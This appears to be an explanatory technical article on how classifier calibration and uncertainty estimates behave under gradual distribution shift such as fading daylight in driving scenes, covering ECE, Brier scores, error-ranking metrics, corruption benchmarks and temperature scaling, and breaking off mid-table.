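# Calibration of uncertainty estimates under gradual distribution shift, and why detecting out-of-distribution inputs is not enough

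## What should a model's confidence do as its inputs drift away from the training data?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and modern classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A classifier is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right: of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Engineers normally check this on examples that they collected along with the training data but did not train on. Once in use, a model soon receives inputs that differ from those examples. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Snoek and Nado's (2020) short account of their research, gives the examples of lenses that blur, sensors that degrade, and chest X-rays that are produced a little differently from one hospital to the next. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and the practical concern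 is whether the model's probabilities still match how often it is right after the shift.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to test networks trained on midday images as the light fades. The task is semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. In the training images, the sun is directly overhead, at an altitude of 90°. For testing, they lowered it in steps of 5° to 15°, then in steps of 1° to −5°, just below the horizon. They used smaller steps near dusk because the scene changes sharply there.

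Performance falls a long way as daylight fades. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, used the same simulator to train a segmentation network on clear daytime scenes and scored it by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted region for each class overlaps the true one. The network scored 83.6% in clear daytime, 60.8% at dawn or dusk and 42.8% at night. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports a sharp drop on real footage when a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, is used at night. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable, so safety depends on whether the network's confidence scores reflect it.

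### From logits to confidence

For each pixel, the last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the classes road, car and pedestrian. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network predicts road with a confidence of 84%, where confidence means the probability it gives to its top prediction.

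Softmax makes the outputs positive and makes them sum to one for any input. It doesn't make predictions with 84% confidence correct 84% of the time. Training pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the training images, but it didn't do the same for images of dusk, because the training set had none.

Confidence is one measure of how far to trust a prediction. An uncertainty score is more general. It is any number that a system attaches to a prediction, with higher values meaning that the prediction is less trustworthy. One minus the confidence is an uncertainty score, and so is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. Other scores measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. A distance of 37, for example, may be useful for comparing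 one prediction with another, but it is not a probability and does not estimate how often the network is right.

### Fading light and unknown objects

Fading light is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the relation of inputs to labels, p(y | x), stays the same. The correct label for a pedestrian at dusk is still "pedestrian", and the network still has that class. A horse walking into the road is a new-class shift if the network has no class for animals, since every label it can choose is wrong.

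A model's confidence should behave differently under covariate shift than on inputs from a new class. Under covariate shift, the model can still be right, so its confidence should match its accuracy. On inputs from a new class, its accuracy is zero, but its highest softmax probability can't be. Snoek and Nado imagine showing an airplane to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The two probabilities sum to one, so at least one must be 50% or higher, and even the least confident output overstates the chance of being right. The best the classifier can do is spread the probability evenly across the classes.

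Experiments differ in whether the shift is gradual or abrupt. In the benchmark study *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested both. For the gradual shift, they distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity each, with the right answer always among the known classes. For the abrupt shift, they took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and fed it photographs of house numbers from a different dataset.

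Fading daylight belongs with the distortions because it is a gradual change. A street doesn't become out-of-distribution at any particular height of the sun, but at some point as the sun goes down, the network starts to miss people. Sun and colleagues also distinguish between what they call discrete and continuous shifts. Their dataset has 4,250 driving sequences in which conditions stay fixed, sorted by severity, and another 600 in which the weather or time of day changes during the drive, which is what a car meets on the road. Either kind can be used to compare confidence with accuracy, as long as the severity varies by degrees.

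### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and it remains however much one knows because the input doesn't determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Dusk adds both kinds. A person in a dark coat may appear as a few nearly black pixels that a shadow could also have produced, and no amount of training will let the network tell the two apart. The network's uncertainty about headlights glaring on a wet road is epistemic, because it has never seen them, and training on some evening footage would help.

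The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A thermal camera, for example, makes the person in the dark coat stand out again. The amount of epistemic uncertainty also depends on how it is defined. *Position* (2025), a critique of the whole division, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain.

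Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce is a more serious problem for drifting inputs, because it matters where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition fails, using a simple example with two input regions. All the training examples come from the first region, where labels are coin flips. In the second region, the label equals a hidden bit. A million more examples from the first region leave the uncertainty about a label in the second at exactly one bit, but a single example from the second removes it. This uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label, and anyone who knew the bit would have none of it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more samples from the same source and a part that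 shrinks only with data from a different source.

By analogy, another million midday images may do little to help a network at dusk. The analogy is loose, since Young's two regions have nothing in common, whereas a street in late afternoon looks much like the same street at noon, so a network can still use much of what it learned. Still, it is a reason not to expect a bigger training set to fix the problem if the new images all come from the same hours of the day.

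### Three questions to put to an uncertainty score

Calibration is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the network is well calibrated, then among all the pixels it labelled at about 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels are correct. This test applies only to scores that are meant to be probabilities.

Error ranking measures whether wrong predictions tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence the network reports would leave the ranking unchanged but ruin the calibration.

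Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an uncertainty score can separate inputs like the training data from inputs drawn from another distribution, regardless of whether the network's predictions on them are correct. Postels and colleagues note that a method can do well at this without taking the predictive model into account. For example, a light meter on a car's dashboard would separate noon from dusk perfectly, but its readings wouldn't show which pixels the network had mislabelled.

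Some papers also use "calibration" for error ranking. Postels and colleagues do so, reasonably, because most of the methods they tested do not return probabilities. Sun and colleagues describe calibration as correlation with the model's error, but then measure the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Below, "calibration" means that the probabilities are numerically right, and "error ranking" means the ordering of errors.

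### The ideal

As a gradual shift grows more severe and accuracy falls, confidence should fall by the same amount. If the network labels 95% of pixels correctly at noon with an average confidence of 95%, and only 70% correctly with the sun on the horizon, its average confidence there should be 70%. Because errors can cancel out in an average, confidence should also match accuracy within each group of predictions with similar confidence. Snoek and Nado make the same point by saying that expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over such groups, should stay unchanged as the shift grows.

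Ideally, a model's confidence should track its accuracy, not how far its inputs are from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues want predictions to become more uncertain with increased shift, but only "assuming shift degrades accuracy". Shift doesn't always do so. An object detector that Sun and colleagues trained in clear daytime conditions had a mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, of 46.9% in those conditions and 47.4% under partly cloudy skies. If the detector became less confident because of the clouds, it would mislead its users, even though its inputs had changed.

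This is difficult because the network's confidence has to reflect how often it fails in conditions for which it was given no examples of failure. Researchers often try three techniques to improve uncertainty estimates.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training by dividing all its logits by one constant. Engineers choose the constant so that the probabilities fit held-out data. With a constant of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "road" drops from 84% to 63% while the prediction stays the same.

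A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. When the networks disagree, the average spreads over several classes and the confidence goes down. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, which takes ten times as much compute as a single network, both for training and for each prediction.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes over the same image, each with different units switched off.

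Temperature scaling uses a fixed constant, and there is little reason to expect a constant fitted on images taken at noon to be right for images taken at dusk. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detection for driving, found that when calibration methods applied after training were tested on corrupted inputs, their calibration dropped to near that of the uncalibrated model. Ensembles and dropout respond to each image, but nothing in their design guarantees that ensemble members or dropout passes will disagree where predictions are likely to be wrong.

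### When to abstain, hand over or stop

A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer. How sure it needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that handing control to a person has a loss of 1 and acting on a wrong prediction has a loss of 20. Acting on a prediction that has probability p of being right then has an average loss of 20 × (1 − p), so the system should act only when p is above 95%. If the light fades until predictions made at 96% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the system still acts on them, and its average loss is 6 per decision instead of the 1 it would have from handing over control.

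Error ranking supports a weaker rule, such as passing the most uncertain 5% of cases to a person. That works while errors are rare, but if they grow to 30% of cases, most of them will fall outside the 5%, and the rule gives no warning that this has happened. A system that relies on OOD detection can stop whenever conditions leave the range of its training data, but it would then stop unnecessarily under the partly cloudy sky.

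A photo classifier can abstain and accept a delay, but a moving car has to slow down or hand control to a driver who is ready, and both take time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this problem since October 2024 in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital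 Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asks questions that any designer of a handover would have to answer. It asks how the system identifies an obscured view, mentioning confidence scores as one possible means, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The investigation is about glare, fog and airborne dust more than nightfall, which headlights may deal with, and the defect is still an allegation.

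## How is calibration measured when the shift comes in degrees?

To test whether a network's confidence still matches its accuracy at dusk, engineers need labelled images from several stages of nightfall and a single measure of calibration that they can compare across stages. When the network outputs probabilities, most engineers use expected calibration error (ECE).

### Expected calibration error

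To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example one bin for 90% to 100%, another for 80% to 90%, and so on. In each bin b, one takes the gap between the average confidence, conf(b), and the accuracy, acc(b), which is the share of predictions that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its n_b predictions out of the total N:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

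Suppose a network classifies 100 clean images. It makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, and it makes 40 at 0.70 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. On blurred versions of the images, it makes 60 predictions at 0.90 with 65% right and 40 at 0.65 with 45% right, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23. Blur cut the accuracy from 78% to 57%, but the average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, because the formula takes absolute values. A network whose accuracy was far higher than its confidence could also have an ECE of 0.23.

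Calibration measurements group predictions into bins by confidence because too few predictions share the same confidence to measure accuracy at each exact value. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that this can introduce error, since opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions at 0.82 confidence that are right 92% of the time and 50 at 0.88 that are right 78% of the time. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero even though confidence is off by 0.10 in each group.

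Sampling noise usually pushes the estimate up instead. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 25 predictions in a bin, all at 0.80, it will sometimes get 18 right and sometimes 22 by chance. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is then about 0.06, even though the true gap is zero. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but increase this noise because each bin holds fewer predictions.

The estimation error in ECE can vary with the severity of the shift. A network's confidences tend to crowd near 1 on clean images. If they spread out as the images degrade, the predictions fall into more bins, with fewer in each on average, and estimation error can then account for a small part of a rise in ECE. Ovadia and colleagues point out that this error is roughly even across bins when each bin holds the same number of predictions.

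The choice of bins affects ECE more for some models than for others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly reported confidences of 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly put many answers in a different bin. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and found only small changes for most methods and no change in how the methods ranked. The choice of bins could easily explain a difference between 0.07 and 0.08, but probably not a jump from 0.07 to 0.23.

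Researchers have tried to avoid choosing the bins arbitrarily. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the histogram with a fitted classifier. To estimate the average absolute gap, the classifier only has to predict whether each stated probability is too high or too low, and each mistake is weighted by how badly calibrated the model is at that point. Neither technique removes the difficulty altogether. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to recover the squared form of ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about the data.

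### Calibrated and useless

ECE also has a more basic weakness that unlimited data would not fix. A classifier for ten equally common classes that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 10% will be right 10% of the time, whichever class it names, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues advise against relying on ECE alone because a forecast that always repeats the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

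This weakness matters more under gradual shift than on ordinary test data. Blurring the test images doesn't change how common the classes are, so the constant forecast has an ECE of zero at every severity. It achieves the ideal of an ECE that stays unchanged as the shift grows, but without using any information from the images. A flat ECE curve is therefore a good result only if the model is also accurate enough to be useful.

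A proper scoring rule closes this loophole. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes that the chance of something is 70% gets the best expected score by stating 70%, and a perfect prediction gets the best score of all. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It compares the whole list of probabilities with the truth, written as y_k = 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and averages the squared differences over the K classes:

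Brier = (1/K) Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The network that gave a pixel probabilities of 84% for road, 11% for car and 4% for pedestrian gets a score of about 0.013 if the pixel is road and about 0.55 if it belongs to a pedestrian.

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is another proper scoring rule. It depends only on the probability given to the true class: −log p(true class). The same pixel has a log loss of 0.17 if it is road and 3.17 if it is a pedestrian. If the network had given "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01% instead of 4%, the log loss for a pedestrian would have been 9.2, while the Brier score could not have exceeded 2/3. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity as a drawback of log loss, since a few tiny probabilities can dominate the average. They list the opposite drawback for the Brier score, which hardly responds to the probabilities of very rare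 events.

Proper scoring rules mix calibration with accuracy, so a worse score under shift does not by itself mean worse calibration. Statisticians deal with this by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

For the network with 100 images, the event to forecast is that the prediction is right, and the confidence is the forecast. With an overall accuracy of a, the uncertainty term is a(1 − a), which is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common. Resolution is the weighted average of (acc(b) − a)². It grows as the groups differ more in accuracy, and higher is better because it means the network separates its good predictions from its bad ones. Reliability is the weighted average of (conf(b) − acc(b))², which is like ECE but with squared gaps, so lower is better despite the name.

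| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.172 | 0.245 |
| Resolution term | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Reliability term | 0.006 | 0.054 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.289 |

The Brier score nearly doubles, but more than half of the rise comes from the uncertainty term, which grew because right and wrong answers are now almost equally common. Miscalibration accounts for about a third. On the blurred images, the network would have scored better by stating 57% confidence every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.245, because its overconfidence raises the score more than its remaining ability to tell good predictions from bad ones lowers it.

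In the full Brier score, which covers every class, the uncertainty term depends on how common the classes are. Blur doesn't change that, so the loss of accuracy appears as lost resolution. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, recommend the Brier score as an alternative to ECE that needs no bins and uses all the predicted probabilities rather than only the highest. That is fair, but measuring calibration in particular still requires separating out the reliability term, and estimating that term from data usually requires bins.

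### When the score is not a probability

None of these formulas can be applied to an uncertainty score like a distance of 37 in feature space. For such scores, researchers measure how well they rank predictions by error, which requires only that the scores can be ordered.

Error AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a network makes four predictions that, sorted from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong and right. The wrong prediction is more uncertain than two of the three right ones, so the error AUROC is 2/3. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every right one.

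Error AUROC doesn't account for the number of errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) shows why this makes comparisons between methods unfair. Dropout and some other methods change the network's predictions as well as its uncertainty, so each method is scored on detecting a different set of errors. A method could score higher by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to detect. Comparisons between severities have the same problem, because a network makes different errors at severity 5 than at severity 1, and some kinds are easier to detect than others.

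They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a measure that includes the classifier's accuracy. Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, starting with the least uncertain, and risk is the error rate among those it keeps. With the four predictions above, keeping one or two gives a risk of 0, keeping three gives 1/3 and keeping all four gives 1/4. The AURC is the average of these four risks, 0.146, and lower is better. With random scores, the expected risk at any coverage is the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, so the expected AURC here would be 0.25.

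Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC punishes confident errors too heavily. The four predictions show the effect. If the error is in last place, the AURC is 0.063. Moving it up to third place adds 0.083, moving it to second adds another 0.125, and moving it to first adds another 0.25. Each move shifts the error by only one place, but the added penalty grows because the error makes up a larger share when fewer predictions are kept.

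Traub and colleagues divide the number of errors the system accepted by the number of all predictions, including those it rejected. Their measure, AUGRC, rises by the same 0.0625 with each move. One can read it as the average risk that a prediction is wrong and goes undetected. Using AUGRC substantially changed the rankings of uncertainty scores on five of their six datasets. Still, some users may want a measure that penalizes confident errors heavily, for example when a car acts only on its most certain predictions and those are the ones that most need to be right.

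Postels and colleagues report error AUROC together with a measure that they introduced, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). Sort N predictions by rising uncertainty and let F(i) be the accuracy of the i least uncertain. A random ordering would have the overall accuracy, F_R, at each step, so the ratio F(i)/F_R shows how much better than random the ordering is. The area under the lift curve is the average of these ratios, less 1 so that random ordering scores zero:

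AULC = −1 + (1/N) Σ_i F(i) / F_R

For predictions in the order right, right, wrong, right, the accuracies are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing each by the overall accuracy of 3/4 gives 1.333, 1.333, 0.889 and 1, which average 1.139, so the AULC is 0.139. The best possible ordering puts the error last and has an AULC of 0.25. The rAULC is the ratio of the two, 0.139 / 0.25 = 0.56. A perfect ordering has an rAULC of 1 and a random one has 0. The rAULC is negative when errors are among the most certain predictions, and in this example it is −1.44 if the error comes first.

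rAULC can be rewritten as a rescaled AURC, (R − A) / (R − B), where A is the AURC of the score, R is the AURC of random ordering and B is the AURC of the best ordering. In the example, this gives (0.25 − 0.146) / (0.25 − 0.063), again 0.56. Traub and colleagues reject a very similar rescaling by other researchers because it inherits AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors, and the same objection applies to rAULC. Dividing by R − B does make networks of different accuracy easier to compare, as intended.

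Postels and colleagues call both error AUROC and rAULC measures of "calibration". Neither depends on how large the confidences are: the four predictions would have an rAULC of 0.56 whether their confidences were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which are too high, or 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, which are too low. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good ranking, although the team's description of error ranking as a relaxation of calibrated probabilities suggests that it does. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its error AUROC is 0.5. Jaeger and colleagues treat ranking and calibration as separate aims, which is the safer way to read any paper that uses the word "calibration" alongside an AUROC.

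### Predicting a quantity

Some networks output a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. For these networks, a prediction interval takes the place of a stated probability. It is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency. To check a network's 90% intervals, we count how many contain the true distance. At noon 90 out of 100 might contain it, which is exactly right, but at dusk only 70 might, which is a coverage error of 20 percentage points. Coverage here means the share of intervals that contain the true value, whereas in a risk-coverage curve it means the share of predictions a system keeps. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) compares five methods this way on six real-world datasets.

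An uninformative forecast can also achieve the right interval coverage. A network can reach 90% coverage by giving every car the same interval of, say, plus or minus 15 metres, if that interval contains the true value nine times out of ten. The study of real-world shifts therefore ranks its methods by interval length as well as by coverage.

*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same loophole in expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), a measure modeled on ECE. ENCE sorts predictions into bins by predicted variance. In each bin, it takes the gap between the typical error the variances imply and the typical error that occurred, then divides that gap by the implied error. A model that gives every prediction the same variance scores a perfect zero if that variance matches its overall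 error. For their temperature predictions, Lakara and colleagues combine ENCE with a measure of how much the stated uncertainties vary, so that identical uncertainties count against a model.

### Corruptions with five levels

All these measures need test data whose shift comes in known steps, and the easiest way to get it is to damage clean images by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and named the result ImageNet-C. They also made CIFAR-10-C from the much smaller photographs of CIFAR-10. Each has 15 types of corruption in four categories:

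- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate low light, the graininess of light itself and bit errors
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of every image. Each category also has one spare type, so *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, counts 19 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions only for testing and discouraged training on them, since blurred images would no longer be a shift for a network trained on blurred images.

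This design keeps each image and its label the same and increases only the severity of the corruption. If the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from severity 2 to severity 4, the added corruption must be the cause.

But the severity levels are not equal units of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, and they adjust for this by dividing a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The steps within one corruption are uneven too. In SwordBench's tests of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, Gaussian noise visibly hurt the model from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. A sharp bend in a curve of ECE against severity may therefore reflect only a large step in the amount of noise.

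SwordBench leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest level, because the corruption often obscures the object. The image is still labelled "dog", but perhaps nobody could tell from the picture. A well-calibrated network's predicted probabilities would then have to move towards the class frequencies. This is reasonable to test, but it is a different ability from recognising a slightly blurred dog with slightly less confidence.

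*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that robustness on corrupted 32 × 32 pixel images, the size used in CIFAR-10, does not predict robustness on larger ones. This finding is about robustness, not calibration, but it is a reason to distrust conclusions about calibration that rest on CIFAR-10-C alone.

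Rotation gives a finer scale. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by increasing angles, and also moved them sideways. Postels and colleagues rotated them from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. An angle is a proper unit, but rotation can change the correct answer. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, and a network that predicts "9" with 95% confidence is counted as badly overconfident even though most people would agree with it. Large angles are therefore a poor test of covariate shift for some digits.

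### A simulated sunset

Postels and colleagues tried to make gradual shift more realistic with CARLA-C, a set of driving images they collected in the CARLA simulator. The training drives cover four simulated towns, with 32 sequences per town and 500 frames per sequence at ten frames a second. For the shifted data, they kept the route and objects the same and changed only the sun's altitude or the rain. The rain increases in four steps, with more cloud, wetter ground and stronger reflections.

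A real fleet could hardly collect data like this, because the traffic changes along with the light from one evening to the next, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. In the simulator, the same pedestrian is in the same place whether the sun's altitude is 5° or 90°, but the light, the rain and the pedestrian are all computer graphics. Postels and colleagues also applied the standard corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets, where only the corruptions are artificial.

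### New hospitals have no severity scale

Outside the laboratory, many shifts don't come in steps. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as those between hospitals, between wildlife cameras in different places, or between satellite images from different years and regions. The task in the hospital dataset is to predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), this dataset has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, 33,560 test patches from the same slides, and 85,054 test patches from a different hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration on eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from new scanners and tissue slides from a laboratory with a different staining procedure.

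With such data one can compute ECE before and after the shift, but one can't plot it against severity, because a change such as a new hospital has no numbered severity level. Quantifying real-world shift is "far from obvious", according to the study of prediction intervals. One could sort hospitals by how much accuracy drops at each, but the order would then depend on the model under test. The satellite images can be ordered by year, but each year doesn't necessarily change the landscape more than the last.

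Natural shifts also tend to change several things at once. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patients and the prevalence of disease all differ between the two sources. A change in prevalence is not strictly a covariate shift, and it can miscalibrate a network even if every image resembles the training images.

The selection of datasets is a subtler problem. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift substantially lowers performance, and left out others, including driving footage from different locations, on which it did not. That makes sense for a benchmark of robustness, but a test of calibration also needs harmless shifts, like the partly cloudy sky, to check whether a model stays confident when it is still accurate.

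Despite these limits, artificial shifts can't replace natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand image corruptions and still fail on a new dataset, though they also cite a case where training with added Gaussian blur improved performance on photographs with real blur. Corruptions and simulators are better for tracing how confidence changes as a shift grows, but natural shifts are a better test of whether a method will work in a new hospital.

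### One score per severity, or one for all?

When a test set has a severity scale, researchers can score each severity separately or pool all the predictions and compute one score. Ovadia and colleagues show results for each severity, summarised over the types of corruption. Postels and colleagues do both. They plot error AUROC and rAULC against severity, but for their main comparison of methods they pool all severities of each corruption, including the clean images, and then average over the corruptions.

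Pooling results from different levels of shift can hide miscalibration. Suppose a network makes every prediction with 0.80 confidence and is right on 90% of clean images and 70% of blurred ones. The ECE is 0.10 on each set. If we pool equal numbers of both, the network is right 80% of the time, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the network is underconfident on clean images and overconfident on blurred ones. The errors cancel across the two sets, just as they can cancel inside a single bin.

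Pooling changes error ranking differently, because it adds comparisons between severities. Suppose a network classifies 100 clean images with 10 errors and 100 blurred images with 40. The pooled set has 50 wrong and 150 right predictions, which form 7,500 pairs. Only 3,300 of these pairs compare images of the same severity. In another 3,600, the wrong prediction is on a blurred image and the right one on a clean image, so any score that rises with blur orders nearly half of all pairs correctly, even if it doesn't separate wrong predictions from right ones among the blurred images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of a related effect in AURC. When predictions come from five separately calibrated rounds of testing, the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs.

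Pooling still has an advantage, because pooled scores can detect a failure that separate scores can't. A car's images come without a severity label, and the car probably uses one uncertainty threshold for handing over control at both noon and dusk. If the network's typical uncertainty didn't rise as the light faded, that threshold would let through too many errors at dusk, even if uncertainty ranked errors well within each hour. Separate scores are also noisy where errors are rare. A network that is 98% accurate makes only 20 errors on 1,000 clean images, and its error AUROC there depends on those 20.

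A pooled score also depends on the mix of severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world, but their test set gives all five severities equal weight, even though heavy fog is surely rarer than haze. In CARLA-C, the mix depends on the choice of sun altitudes. There are 36 between 90° and −5°, and 21 of them are at 15° or lower. If each altitude supplies the same number of frames, a score pooled over the sunset mostly measures calibration in low sun and dusk. That may suit someone designing a handover, but it is very different from an average over a day's driving.

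## What happens to calibration as the shift grows, and why?

A network's weights don't change between noon and dusk, so if its confidence matched its accuracy at noon but not at dusk, the change in the images must be the cause. Calibration here means that the probabilities are numerically right, and a change in the images can make them wrong even if the network handles each kind of image as well as before.

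### A changing mix of inputs

A network's accuracy at a given confidence is an average over all the inputs that get that confidence, and those inputs may have little in common. Suppose half of the pixels labelled at 0.80 confidence are in sunlight, where the network is right 95% of the time, and half are in shadow, where it is right 65% of the time. The average is 80%, so the network is calibrated at this confidence. As the shadows lengthen, the pixels labelled at 0.80 become 10% sunlit and 90% shaded, and their accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68.

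The network hasn't become worse at either kind of pixel. For any grouping of the inputs,

P(right | confidence c) = Σ_g P(group g | confidence c) × P(right | g, c)

The network is calibrated at noon as long as the whole sum equals c. A shift changes the groups' shares, which changes the sum. If the network had given sunlit pixels a confidence of 0.95 and shaded pixels 0.65, it would have stayed calibrated however the two were mixed.

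A changing mix can also cause underconfidence. If the sunlit share had risen to 90%, the accuracy would have been 0.92 and a confidence of 0.80 would have been too low. A changing mix is therefore a reason to expect calibration to drift, but not in a particular direction. If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can sometimes correct for the drift by reweighting held-out examples.

### A temperature fitted in good light

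Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that temperature scaling fixed this surprisingly well on most datasets. But the fitted temperature stays the same when the images change.

With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, the gap between the two logits, and on the temperature T:

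confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

Suppose the margin is 3 on clean images and the network is right 88% of the time. Its unscaled confidence is 0.95, which is too high, and a temperature of 1.5 brings it down to 0.88. Blur then reduces the margin to 2.4 and the accuracy to 65%. At the same temperature, the confidence is 0.83. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of about 3.9.

| Temperature | Confidence on clean images (accuracy 0.88) | Confidence on blurred images (accuracy 0.65) |
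|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3.9 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

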